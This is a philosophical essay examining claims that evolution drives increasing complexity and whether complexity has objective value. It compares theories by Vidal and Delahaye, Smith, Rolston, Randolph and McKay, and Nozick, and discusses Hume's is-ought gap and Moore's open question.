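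There may be no single answer for all of life. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that a trend can be passive overall but driven within particular groups. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, developed a way to divide a trend into driven and passive portions and applied it to the size of fossil rodents.

### Parasites and changing environments

Many parasites have become simpler. A tapeworm has no mouth or gut, because it lives in food that its host has already digested. The barnacle *Sacculina* begins life as a swimming larva with legs, but the adult is little more than a sac of eggs on a crab's belly and a network of threads inside the crab. *Law of Genome Evolution Direction* (2008) proposes that the amount of useful information in genomes always grows, but it treats parasitic bacteria as "retrogression" and excludes them. Parasites make up too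 large a share of living species to be left out of a general claim about life.

Adami, Ofria and Collier's *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) offers a better argument for a driven trend. They define a genome's complexity as the amount of information it stores about its environment. Mutation changes genomes at random, and selection keeps the versions that suit the environment better. They argue that selection therefore forces this information to increase in a fixed environment.

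The argument that evolution increases complexity applies only while the environment stays fixed, so the tapeworm is not a counterexample. Its ancestors' environment changed when they began living inside a gut, where genes for catching and digesting food no longer carried information about their surroundings. But environments rarely stay fixed for millions of years, so the argument doesn't show that gains in complexity have outweighed losses.

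Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) argues that systems with more functions are fitter because they can deal with more disturbances. It also quotes Heylighen's warning that we often cannot say which of two systems has greater functional complexity. For example, a polar bear and a camel can each survive conditions that would kill the other. An animal would clearly rank above both only if it could survive everything that either can.

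### The zero-force evolutionary law

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that complexity tends to increase even without natural selection. They call this the zero-force evolutionary law. Six identical mugs will chip and fade in different ways, and after ten years no two will be alike. In the same way, accidental changes accumulate in organisms and make similar parts more different. McShea counts an animal with more kinds of part as more complex.

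Suppose two vertebrae start at the same length, and random heritable changes independently lengthen or shorten each by one unit per generation. After *t* generations, the average squared difference between their lengths is 2*t*. After 100 generations it is 200, so they will typically differ by about 14 units, even though neither has become more useful.

This tendency doesn't have to produce a trend. McShea compares it to leaning against his house, which doesn't move because other forces resist his push. Selection may keep parts alike if an animal needs them to match, as with its left and right legs.

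The law also concerns a different kind of complexity from the one most complexity ethicists value. By McShea's standard, a wrecked car is still complex because it has many different parts. Vidal and Delahaye value organised complexity, which they measure by logical depth, and random damage adds very little of it. At most, the tendency the law describes gives selection more varied material to organise.

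### Complexity and evolutionary success

If complexity can increase without selection, it can also increase at the expense of fitness. McShea asks whether a complex species is successful if its complexity makes it prone to extinction. An example might be an orchid with an elaborate flower that only one kind of moth can pollinate, because the orchid will die out if the moth does.

McShea answers that the orchid would succeed by one standard and fail by another. Evolution promotes fitness, diversity and complexity, and perhaps body size and other things. He says that nature "values" them, meaning only that evolution tends to produce them. We have no common unit for weighing them against each other, so he doubts that a species can have an overall score for evolutionary success.

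Human standards may give a third answer. McShea imagines a species that spreads by using up its resources and wiping out its competitors. It does well by the standard of growth, but most people would hesitate to call it a success. He rejects appeals to God, reason, values that nature literally holds, individual preference and culture. He thinks only two standards seem usable in a scientific study of success: what the evolutionary process promotes and what people generally approve of. He sees no objective way to choose between them, and success by one is not evidence of success by the other.

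He also warns against changing standards halfway through an argument. For example, someone might measure complexity by levels of nesting, find that it has increased, and then add that humans have reached a new level because they have language. Language may make humans complex in some way, but it isn't a level of nesting.

### The major transitions

McShea finds a similar problem in the best-known list of large steps in the history of life, the eight "major transitions" that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified in 1995. Separate replicating molecules came together in compartments, and genes joined into chromosomes. DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had both stored information and driven chemical reactions. Complex cells arose from simpler ones, and sexual populations from asexual ones. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi, some solitary animals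 formed colonies, and primate societies became human societies with language.

In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer survive outside a cell.

McShea accepts that the transitions happened and finds the explanations of them plausible. But he cannot find one standard by which every step is an increase in complexity: genes inside a chromosome are an example of nesting, for instance, but the arrival of language is not. He suspects that the list is really ordered by closeness to human beings. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages in general to become more complex.

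McShea reports that no higher level of nesting has evolved since tightly integrated colonies of bryozoans, small sea animals that grow in mats and branches, appeared about 480 million years ago.

### Wong and Hazen's law

In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and their colleagues proposed a law that covers minerals and stars as well as living things. According to *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations "are subjected to selection for one or more functions". "Function" here includes simply lasting, so a mineral that resists weathering has one. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hazen came to see the division between life and non-life as false. In 2007 he and Szostak, who invented the measure of functional information, had found that it increased in a computer simulation of evolving algorithms.

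Functional information is high when few of the possible arrangements do a job well enough. If a thousand arrangements out of a million do it, each has about 10 bits. If selection becomes so strict that only one in a million is good enough, that one has about 20 bits. But the figure for the original thousand also rises to 20 bits, although they have not changed, if new materials increase the possible arrangements to a billion and the number that work stays at a thousand.

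It is also hard to measure. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) notes that an exact figure requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each performs the function. A protein made of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so researchers can calculate exact values only for very small systems or simulations.

The American biologist Michael Lynch rejects recent attempts by physicists, chemists and geologists to find new laws of evolution. In an abstract quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), he calls their numerical measures almost meaningless and accuses them of confusing mutation with selection. He also says there is no evidence that natural selection relentlessly favours complexity. This last criticism is less damaging to a law that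 applies only when selection favours a function and the other conditions hold, but such a law doesn't predict that life as a whole will become more complex.

Another critic, Root-Bernstein, objects to the phrase "selection for", which she thinks does not fit evolutionary biology. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, call this a matter of semantics and deny that any agent steers nature towards a goal. They also say their law allows simple things to remain common.

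### Ten thousand years of societies

There is better evidence of a trend in human societies. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used the Seshat database to compare 414 societies from the last 10,000 years. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, one where centralised government had appeared early, one where it had appeared late, and one in between. For each area, they recorded which society occupied it at the turn of every century.

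Researchers collected data on 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics of societies: population, territory, the size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, record-keeping, literature and money. The single scale that best captured the variation between societies in these characteristics accounted for 77.2 per cent of it. One overall mark can similarly summarise much of a school report, because pupils who do well in mathematics often do well in other subjects too.

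Scores on this scale generally rose over time, with some steep declines. Turchin and his colleagues suggest that progress tends to accumulate because societies keep useful inventions when they shrink. Italy, for example, had writing and coins before the rise of Rome and kept them after its fall. They also think the data support the idea that something drives the trend, possibly competition through war.

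The scale measures a particular kind of complexity, roughly the ability to coordinate large numbers of people. Turchin and colleagues mention the Aranda of Australia, whose elaborate rules about who may marry whom would add little to their score. Some archaeologists object that such measures give too much weight to hierarchy and too little to cooperation between equals. Turchin's team accepts that coding the variables required subjective judgements, and doesn't claim that complex societies are better.

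The records also have gaps. About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries were missing, and the researchers filled them with estimates instead of discarding those societies. They predicted North America's characteristics very well from the pattern in other regions, but their predictions for South-East Asia, which had only eight societies, were little better than guessing the average. Gaps can change a result. In 2021 some of the same researchers retracted a later Seshat paper on religion after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence of moralising gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them.

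### Collapse through diminishing returns

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter offers an explanation for the declines. He argues that societies become more complex to solve problems. They appoint officials, build canals and raise armies, all of which cost money. The most useful measures usually come first, so later ones bring smaller benefits for the same cost.

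Suppose a kingdom gives each official ten sacks of grain a year. The first organises a granary and saves a hundred sacks, the tenth saves twelve and the twentieth saves three. By then, adding an official uses more grain than it saves, and the kingdom has less in reserve for a drought or an invasion. Tainter thinks that people in this position may lose less by letting the state break up than by continuing to support it. His main example is the western Roman Empire, which at first paid for its expansion with the wealth it conquered but later had to tax its own farmers heavily to defend its borders.

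Historians can measure taxes and the silver content of coins, but the overall return on a society's complexity is much harder to measure. Knowing that a society collapsed may also make them too ready to conclude that its returns had fallen. Collapse isn't inevitable. Tainter later argued that the Byzantine Empire survived its losses in the seventh century by simplifying its army and administration. If he is right, a society that always tries to become more complex may lose much of the complexity it already has.

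### Complexity in a closed system

On the largest scale, physics suggests that complexity may be temporary. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) compares the universe to a cup of coffee with cream on top. The cup is easy to describe before the liquids mix, because it has two layers, and afterwards, because it is all one colour. It is hardest to describe in between, when it is full of swirls. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases the whole time.

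They simulated the cup as a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the computer picked two neighbouring cells with different contents and swapped them. To measure complexity, they blurred the picture by averaging nearby cells, then recorded how small a compression program could make the resulting file. Blurring removed the random detail that would otherwise have made the fully mixed cup seem the most complex. The measured complexity rose and then fell. Doubling the width of the grid roughly doubled the peak and quadrupled the time needed to reach it.

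In a second version, particles of cream moved independently and could share a cell. Measured complexity rose and fell here too, but mostly because the program sorted the blurred cells into three shades, and cells near the boundary between two shades flickered at random. When the researchers corrected for this, almost all of the rise disappeared, as expected from their mathematics. For a grid *n* cells wide after *t* steps, one can work out the blurred picture from *n* and *t* alone, so describing it takes at most about log₂ *n* + log₂ *t* bits plus a constant. In the version with swapping, the rise remained after the correction.

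Even that result isn't a proof, because compression gives only an upper limit on complexity. The choice of what to blur also depends partly on what people notice. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a pattern can look complex without taking long to produce, so swirls of cream may have little of the logical depth that Vidal and Delahaye value.

The universe began as a smooth, hot plasma and now contains galaxies, stars and planets. Physicists expect that in about 10¹⁰⁰ years it will contain only thinly scattered particles. The Earth receives energy from the Sun, so it is not a closed system, and complexity here could keep increasing for a very long time. But if the universe as a whole behaves like the cup, nobody can sustain complexity forever.

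## Theories that count complexity as good in itself

Whether complexity is increasing and whether it is good are separate questions. A disease doesn't become good by spreading, and a garden may be worth planting even if frost will kill it. The argument's third premise, that perpetuating complexity is objectively good, therefore needs a theory of value to support it. Vidal and Delahaye offer one that assigns value to complexity itself, while similar-sounding theories assign it to living things, variety or the ability to reason. The difference matters in practice, because if only living things have value, there is no reason to save a painting that nobody will see.

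### Work stored in structure

Vidal and Delahaye value a thing for the work that went into its structure, which they measure by logical depth. Their imperatives to preserve, augment and recursively promote organised complexity also cover things that are simple or have no present use. They would look after the Earth's climate because living things depend on it, and encourage free access to research because it lets people build on earlier work at little cost. They would also keep theories that seem useless, since some find a use later. Einstein needed non-Euclidean geometries for his theory of relativity decades after mathematicians had invented them.

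It is less clear why work should make a thing valuable. Vidal and Delahaye say that the blockchain, the shared record of payments behind the digital currency Bitcoin, has great logical depth, and they offer it as a practical link between depth and intrinsic value. Computers extend this record by guessing numbers until one passes a test, and the guessing serves only to make the record hard to forge. If work alone gave a thing value, the record would deserve protection even if everyone had stopped using Bitcoin, but most people would then see no harm in deleting it.

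When discussing science, Vidal and Delahaye count only "well-formed and well-informed" effort, which sensibly excludes the years a researcher spends on a careless mistake. Logical depth already excludes such waste, since it measures only the work that a computer cannot avoid. But as far as anyone knows, Bitcoin's guessing is unavoidable too. To exclude it, we would have to judge which work is worth doing, and we cannot judge that from the amount of work.

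### Agreement with values people already hold

Vidal and Delahaye also argue that their theory leads to many values people already hold. They think a universal ethics should justify the values that human societies share, and cite research finding that all societies condemn murder, theft and lying and approve of health, friendship and honesty.

In Vidal and Delahaye's theory, murder is wrong because each person is a unique and very deep structure, built from genes, learning and experience, and injury is wrong because it damages that structure. The theory also explains why conservationists worry more about a rhinoceros than a rat: if the last rhinoceroses die, nobody can recover what was in them. They find the same idea in the story of Noah's ark. Noah preserves complexity by saving some animals of every species, and promotes it by saving both sexes so that the animals can breed.

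Other common values are harder to reconcile with the view that complexity is good in itself. Many people would rather read an airport thriller than a novel by a Nobel prizewinner. Vidal and Delahaye reply that what we enjoy can differ from what we value, since the same people might save the prizewinner's novel if they had to destroy the last copy of one of the books.

Minimalist art is harder for the theory to explain, because a nearly blank canvas can be famous. Vidal and Delahaye suggest that the complexity of such a work may lie in the new relations it creates with the world. But those relations depend on what viewers know and notice, which weakens the claim that the value is objective. If relations count, a supporter of the theory could also find hidden complexity in almost anything people admire, so the theory's agreement with our tastes would be very weak evidence for it.

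People also differ in complexity, and Vidal and Delahaye admit that their theory, read strictly, would value a genius above an average person. They avoid this result by arguing that unequal treatment would cause social and political trouble, so equal rights are better for society as a whole. This makes equality depend on its effects, but most people who believe in equal rights would not give them up if a caste system turned out to produce more complexity. Vidal and Delahaye likewise say that we should prefer a totalitarian society if it turned out to be better at preserving and creating complexity, though they expect it to be worse.

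Even where the agreement is real, it is evidence only for someone who already trusts the values concerned. Philosophers often test a moral theory against firm convictions, much as scientists test a theory against observations. In *Value Theory* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka welcomes attempts to unify our values, but says that unification cannot justify ignoring values that seem compelling. By this standard, explaining why murder is wrong supports Vidal and Delahaye's theory, but the theory also implies that there is little wrong with an hour of agony that leaves no lasting damage, which counts against it.

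A supporter of the whole four-step argument cannot use this test. The second premise is that evolved values have no authority. If that is true, agreement with our horror of murder does not support the theory, just as matching a random answer key does not show that a pupil is right. If our horror of murder does have authority, the second premise is false. Vidal and Delahaye avoid this problem because they do not dismiss evolved values.

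Evolution may also explain the agreement without appealing to objective value. People are very complex structures, and selection would have made us protect ourselves and our children whether or not complexity was good.

### Reason, sociality and culture

The philosopher Kelly Smith asks in *Manifest Complexity* (2014) what we would owe to living things on other planets. He starts from the old idea that reason gives a being value of its own, because only a being that can understand rules can think about ethics. At a meeting on the subject, a rabbi asked him, "Why reason instead of love?" Smith replied that acting lovingly requires understanding other people, which takes reason. But the question led him to look more closely at how reason, emotion and social life are connected.

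Smith now thinks that reason, flexible social behaviour and culture evolve together, as what he calls the sociality-reason-culture triad. Ants are social, but their behaviour isn't flexible in this sense because their genes largely fix how they treat one another. Among animals that do adapt their behaviour, good problem-solvers such as apes and crows tend to live in groups. Dolphins' brains became much larger for their bodies at about the time dolphins became social. Smith also expects the connection on theoretical grounds, because reasoning animals that can work together should defeat those that can't, and groups that pass on discoveries should defeat groups that have to make them again.

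All this evidence comes from one planet, where there are few separate cases to compare. Octopuses are clever, but biologists have usually considered them solitary. Smith suggests they may be on their way to becoming social, since they can recognise one another. This is possible, but if every exception counts as a species in transition, it is hard to see what would refute the theory.

Smith uses the triad to divide living things into three classes. The highest includes humans and any aliens advanced enough to contact us. Smith holds that we must not treat these beings merely as means, and may kill one only where it would be acceptable to kill a human. He thinks truly intelligent machines would probably be our moral equals too.

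Dogs and other animals that can take part in our societies without understanding ethics have lesser intrinsic value. Smith thinks it would be wrong to kill a dog for sport, but that killing one might be a duty if it significantly advanced science.

Smith holds that microbes, plants and very simple animals have only instrumental value. He thinks a mining company still could not do as it liked with bacteria on Mars, because their use should benefit humanity as a whole. He gives some weight to the chance that these bacteria might evolve into intelligent beings in hundreds of millions of years, but not much, since the bacteria in his bathroom might do the same. He would not give up a human colony on Mars to protect the bacteria there.

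In Smith's theory, value belongs first to the species, and individuals have value because they are members of it. A castaway who will never meet another person therefore keeps her full value, as does someone whose ability to reason is very limited. Smith thinks social groups need such a rule, because healthy people would have little reason to stay in a group that would abandon them when they fell ill.

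Smith turns to complexity only when he looks for a deeper foundation. He suggests that the goal of all life may be to produce ever greater complexity, and that beings with the triad may be the best means to it. He calls this idea "highly speculative" and accepts that the attempt may fail. He gives two arguments for the moral authority of the triad, one adapted from Immanuel Kant and one from Aristotle, and admits that both are controversial.

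The deeper foundation also fits badly with the three classes. If humans matter because they produce complexity, they are valuable as a means, and a mindless process that produced more of it would matter more. If humans matter for their own sake, Smith doesn't need the goal of complexity to explain why. In his classification, the plants of a rainforest have no value of their own, however complex the forest is.

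### Value before anyone values

The philosopher William James wrote that whatever value our worlds seem to have is a gift of "the spectator's mind". On this view, a waterfall is not beautiful until somebody sees it. The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston disagrees in *Are Values in Nature Subjective or Objective?* (1982). He accepts that people bring new kinds of value into the world, such as the enjoyment of a view, but thinks they also discover value that existed before them.

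One of Rolston's examples is haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. It evolved from a simpler molecule and adjusts better to the body's need for oxygen, such as when a hawk is flying. He considers this a valuable step that was important long before any biochemist noticed it.

He also points out that we can be wrong about natural beauty. He imagines admiring the moon over a misty summit and then discovering that it is the disc of a microwave antenna, which spoils the experience. He takes this as a sign that our judgements of value have to fit the facts. But a subjectivist can easily explain the case by saying that the observer values moonlight, doesn't value antennas, and mistook an antenna for the moon.

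Rolston (1999) develops the biological side of his theory in *Genes, Genesis and God*. When an elk rubs its antlers on a tree and damages the bark, the tree releases tannin, which kills invading bacteria, and then repairs the wound. Rolston calls an organism's genes a "normative set" because they distinguish the state it is in from the state it ought to reach. He says that a great deal matters *for* a plant, even though things may not matter *to* it. He estimates that plants, microbes and animals with little or no central nervous system make up over 98 per cent of species, so a theory that requires feeling would exclude nearly all species.

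He finds value in species as well. A female grizzly bear doesn't need cubs to be healthy, but without cubs the species would soon die out. Ecosystems have what he calls systemic value, because they produce and support everything else. In the earlier article he includes crystals, rivers and Mount Rainier among nature's "projects", and writes, "Anything is of value here which has a good story to it." Complexity is only one of the things he values. He also distinguishes complexity from diversity, since beetles can become more diverse without becoming more complex.

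Rolston asks readers to imagine a nuclear war whose fallout sterilises all humans and other mammals but leaves plants, reptiles, birds and invertebrates unharmed. He thinks the last people should not destroy what remains, even though no human will ever enjoy it. Many readers will agree, but perhaps because they are thinking of the birds, which can suffer and probably enjoy things. Rolston says this is not his reason. A better test would leave only moss and bacteria, and fewer people would be sure that destroying those was wrong.

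The main difficulty is inferring what is good from what is good for an organism. Human blood is good for the malaria parasite, whose genes keep it alive and help it spread, but that gives a doctor no reason to withhold treatment. The states that organisms maintain are much like what Elżanowski called teleonomic values, which selection can maintain without making them worth having.

Critics might accuse Rolston of deriving values from bare facts. He denies this because he thinks nature contained value from the start. He says that people who think value began with minds have to explain how it came from a valueless world, and that this is a problem for them, not for him. But Rolston himself accepts that life came from lifeless matter, and value may have arisen in a similar way when animals began to feel.

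### The richness and diversity of life

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds. The rules based on it have mainly protected scientific research, since bacteria from Earth could ruin a search for life on Mars. In *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life* (2011), the ethicist Richard Randolph and the NASA planetary scientist Christopher McKay argue that the rules should also serve the goal in the paper's title.

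Randolph and McKay give intrinsic value to every organism, including microbes, but none to non-living things. This value requires a minimum of respect but doesn't forbid killing. Explorers who found life in a Martian cave would first have to study it without contact and learn what it needed to flourish. They could then take samples, as long as this didn't endanger the species or its ecosystem. Randolph and McKay would not insist on sterilised equipment for the surface of Mars, where ultraviolet light would kill microbes from Earth or protective containers would keep them dormant.

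Smith had objected in an earlier essay that decisions become harder as more things have intrinsic value. He imagined himself dying of thirst in a lifeboat with his son and his dog, Cleo. He thought it was clear that Cleo would have to go overboard, because she had no intrinsic value. Randolph and McKay agree that the dog must go but think she has intrinsic value. They point out that if Cleo were Smith's daughter, his rule would not tell him whom to save. If he then jumped overboard to save both children, nobody would conclude that he had no intrinsic value.

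They are right that a thing can have intrinsic value and still be outweighed by other values. This helps their own theory but weakens the fourth premise of the argument about complexity, that the objective good overrides our other values, because showing that complexity has intrinsic value wouldn't show that it outweighs them.

One of Randolph and McKay's two reasons for their goal is that nearly every religion and philosophy values life, so people with very different beliefs can agree on it. Seeking such agreement is a sensible way to choose rules for an international space programme, but agreement doesn't make a value objective. The agreement may also be narrower than it looks, since someone whose religion teaches that human life is sacred may have no opinion about bacteria.

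Their other reason is a "cosmic Golden Rule". If powerful aliens came to Earth, we would want them to let life here flourish, so we should do the same for weaker life elsewhere. We would also be glad if aliens who visited billions of years ago had left the first microbes alone. This is a good argument for not wrecking an inhabited world, but a much weaker one for spreading life to a barren world, where there is nobody to treat as we would want to be treated. The argument also starts from what we would want, which is an odd place to start for anyone who thinks our wants have no authority.

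Protecting diversity and respecting each organism are also separate aims. For example, conservationists sometimes protect the diversity of life on an island by killing thousands of goats to save a few rare plants.

### Unity in variety

The American philosopher Robert Nozick reached a similar position without relying on evolution. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a thing has intrinsic value to the degree that it has "organic unity", meaning that it unites varied material into a whole. More variety adds value if the thing stays equally unified, and so does more unity if it stays equally varied. A good novel has both because its varied characters, events and themes belong together, whereas a blank wall lacks variety and a rubbish heap lacks unity.

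Art critics have praised unity in variety for centuries. Nozick extended the idea to living things, whose many different parts work together, and to scientific theories, such as one that explains both the tides and the fall of an apple. On this view, minds rank high because they combine what a person sees, remembers and wants.

Endless repetition and random noise both have little organic unity, just as they have little organised complexity. But organic unity doesn't depend on how long a thing takes to produce. A folk tune that someone made up in five minutes may be beautifully unified but have little logical depth. Nobody has a precise way to measure organic unity either, and people may disagree about how unified a thing is for the same reasons they disagree about how good it is.

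An efficient extortion racket is another problem. It may combine accountants, informers and thugs into a smoothly working whole, but its organisation makes it worse. A defender of Nozick can reply that the racket destroys more unity than it has, because it ruins families and businesses. But that is not the main reason people object to extortion, and the reply would excuse a racket that somehow left its victims' lives in good order.

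The English philosopher G. E. Moore had earlier used a similar phrase for a different idea. According to *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Moore's principle is that a whole's value need not equal the sum of the values its parts have separately. For example, pleasure may be good by itself, but a man's pleasure at his rival's broken leg may make the situation worse. Moore would say the pleasure is still good but the combination adds something bad. Others, including Christine Korsgaard, think a part's value can change when it joins a whole, so the pleasure may itself be bad. Neither version implies that unified things are better, so someone can accept Moore's principle and reject Nozick's theory.

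Nozick's idea has also influenced environmental ethics. The dissertation *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* uses degree of organic unity to explain the intrinsic value of ecosystems, populations and species. This could lead to different priorities from Rolston's. A bear's organs depend on each other much more closely than the bears of a continent do, so the individual might have more organic unity than the species.

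Nozick makes no claim about where evolution is heading, so his theory could be true even if life has no tendency to become more complex. But someone who dismisses evolved values could reject it as easily as Vidal and Delahaye's, because the appeal of Nozick's theory comes from the fact that novels, animals and minds, which we already value, all have organic unity.

### Five theories compared

Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, survey the ways nonhuman things might have intrinsic value. They separate theories based on what people or other subjects value from theories that tell us to value something regardless of what anyone values. A democracy that protects a forest because its citizens love forests is following the first kind of theory. Under the second kind, they list life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity, aesthetic quality and everything. They don't list complexity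 separately, and someone who praises the complexity of a rainforest could have almost any of these in mind.

| Theory | What has value | Role of consciousness | Preservation or growth | Claimed ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidal and Delahaye | organised complexity, living or not | none required | both, and support for whatever achieves either | the work that produced it; agreement with existing values |
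| Smith | species with reason, sociality and culture, and their members | reason required for full value | growth, especially through science and culture | what any reasoning species would accept; perhaps a goal of all life |
| Rolston | organisms, species, ecosystems and some landforms | none required, but it adds new values | mainly preservation, including of natural processes | organisms' own goods; our experience of nature |
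| Randolph and McKay | every organism; the richness and diversity of life | none required | both | a value that most traditions share; the cosmic Golden Rule |
| Nozick | whatever unifies varied material | none required, but minds rank high | both | what the things we value have in common |

Suppose explorers find bacteria in a Martian cave where their government wants to build a colony. Smith would let the colony go ahead unless humanity had a better use for the bacteria, such as studying them. Randolph and McKay would stop the building at least until scientists knew how to keep the bacteria and their ecosystem alive. Rolston would want to protect the bacteria for their own sake, and perhaps the cave as well. Vidal and Delahaye would have to weigh the loss of an irreplaceable structure against the complexity a colony might create. Nozick's theory would require a similar comparison, but of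 organic unity.

The theories also differ on whether we have a reason to save the only manuscript of a forgotten symphony. On Vidal and Delahaye's theory and on Nozick's, we do, even if no one will ever play it. For Smith, and for Randolph and McKay, the manuscript matters only if it is useful to someone. Rolston's theory concerns value in nature and doesn't settle the question.

The third premise is that both biological and civilisational complexity are good. Randolph and McKay's arguments support only the biological part, and so do most of Rolston's. Smith's arguments support the civilisational part but imply that plants and microbes are valuable only for their uses. Of the five theories, only Vidal and Delahaye's supports both parts without qualification. Nozick's supports them only to the extent that complex things are also unified.

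## Whether natural selection can give a goal authority over us

Vidal and Delahaye value complex things for the work that went into them, and Nozick valued whatever unites varied material. Other writers think we ought to perpetuate complexity, whether or not we want to, because life has been producing it for billions of years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that philosophers who ask where morality comes from usually want to know what justifies it, which is a different question from how people came to have it. Anyone who appeals to natural selection for normative authority has to explain why the way a goal arose gives us a reason to pursue it.

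### The direction of evolution

The simplest argument appeals to where evolution is heading:

1. Evolution tends to produce more complex organisms and societies.
2. Whatever evolution tends to produce is good.
3. More complex organisms and societies are therefore good.

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer came close to this view. He thought that everything from the solar system to the economy starts out simple and uniform and becomes complex and varied, and that more highly evolved conduct is better conduct. But he didn't rely on evolution alone. He thought life was worth prolonging only if it brought more pleasure than pain, so for him pleasure made the direction of evolution good.

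The evidence for a general trend towards complexity is mixed, but even a clear trend would not show that evolution tends towards the good. *The Beginning and the End* quotes Spencer's 1851 complaint that laws protecting the poor interfered with a natural order in which society was "constantly excreting" its unhealthy and slow members. Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, notes that many people consider this tradition, usually called Social Darwinism, morally pernicious.

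The biologist T. H. Huxley, who had defended Darwin's theory in public for decades, attacked such arguments in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral feelings had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist. He thought societies improve by resisting the struggle for existence, not by imitating it. Fieser (2001), in *Evolution and Ethics*, summarises his criticism as the claim that human culture, not natural selection, created ethics.

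Huxley's grandson Julian, also a biologist, replied in another Oxford lecture fifty years later. He thought his grandfather had separated ethics from evolution too sharply, because humans continue evolution through culture, passing on ideas as well as genes. He saw progress in living things' growing awareness and control of their surroundings, and thought people should keep the way open for more of it. His doctrine is far kinder than Spencer's, but its authority comes from his approval of certain trends, not from evolution. Evolution also produced the tapeworm, which he did not count as progress.

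### Hume's gap

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the general problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality began by describing God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly switched to "ought" and "ought not". He asked them to explain how a statement about what ought to be could follow from statements about what is.

Suppose a cook says, "These mushrooms are poisonous, so you ought not to serve them." Her conclusion follows only if we add the premise that you ought not to poison your guests, which she leaves out because it is so obvious. Logicians know of exceptions to the rule that no "ought" follows from facts alone, but they are trivial. From "it is raining" we can validly infer "either it is raining or you ought to give me your car", but this doesn't show that you ought to give me your car.

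The argument from direction becomes valid if we add its missing premise, that whatever evolution tends to produce is good. Without that premise, we could describe the whole history of life and still have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

*The Beginning and the End* reads Hume as objecting only to writers who move from "is" to "ought" without justifying it. Vidal thinks we will derive "oughts" from facts anyway and should concentrate on doing it well. As an example, he argues that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it, and asks, "Who would challenge this reasoning?" Hardly anyone would, but only because hardly anyone doubts the unstated premise that we should provide what humans need. Yet human needs are among the things that complexity is supposed to override.

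*Evolution to Autonomy* also replies that Hume based his scepticism on Newton's physics, and that relativity, quantum mechanics and complex systems theory have since changed our picture of the world. But the gap would exist under any physics. A scientist who replaces a simple description of the mushrooms with a very sophisticated one still can't derive a rule about dinner parties from it.

Facts still matter once we have an "ought" to combine them with. Felis observes in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* that every ethical theory seems to depend on some view of human nature. For example, if we ought to help babies thrive, it matters that they do badly when nobody holds them. Stewart, too, combines facts about evolution with a preference for life over oblivion that he thinks people already have.

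### Moore's open question

Someone might try to close Hume's gap by defining "good" as "more complex", so that a fact about complexity would already be a fact about goodness. The standard objection is in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). As Ruse (2017) explains, Moore attacked attempts to define "good" by some other property, such as pleasure, desire or evolutionary progress. He called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, a name people now often use for Hume's problem too.

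We can sensibly ask whether a more complex tax code would be a good thing, and most taxpayers would answer no. If "good" meant "more complex", we would only be asking whether a more complex tax code would be more complex, which is like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought that for any natural property, we can sensibly ask whether something that has it is good. He concluded that "good" does not mean any natural property, and that goodness must be a simple quality that we cannot define.

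Rebus Community's *Evolutionary Ethics* distinguishes goodness itself from people's concept of it. It reports evidence that intuitions about ethical concepts differ considerably, so a test based on the intuitions of Western academics may show only how those academics think. The warning is fair, but it would help the case for complexity as an objective good only if some people could not tell being complex from being good, and it is hard to think of any who couldn't.

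A better reply to Moore is that two words can differ in meaning and still name the same thing, and we may need evidence to find this out. For most of history people could understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. The question was open, even though water was H₂O all along. So Moore's argument shows at most that "good" and "complex" differ in meaning, which leaves open whether goodness and complexity are the same thing.

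But we can make a discovery of this kind only if we already know what the thing does. Chemists knew that water was the liquid that fell as rain, filled lakes and put out fires, and they found that this liquid was H₂O. To make a similar discovery about goodness, we would first have to say what goodness does. The obvious answer is that it gives us reason to protect and pursue the things that have it. We would then have to show that complexity gives us such a reason, which is what identifying goodness with complexity was meant to prove.

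The philosopher Richard Boyd, who developed this kind of theory in the 1980s, suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs and support one another, such as friendship and creative work. So even if goodness is a natural property we can discover, it may be much closer to what humans want than to complexity.

### Arguments from thermodynamics

Some writers look to physics for the direction that biology does not supply. *The Beginning and the End* traces the idea to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, whose rule of 1912 was "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." Free energy is energy that can do useful work. In 1979 Robert Freitas proposed a "thermoethics", which requires living beings to minimize the disorder of the universe by building as much complexity as possible into the available matter and energy. He also held that a being's rights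 increase with the amount of order in it.

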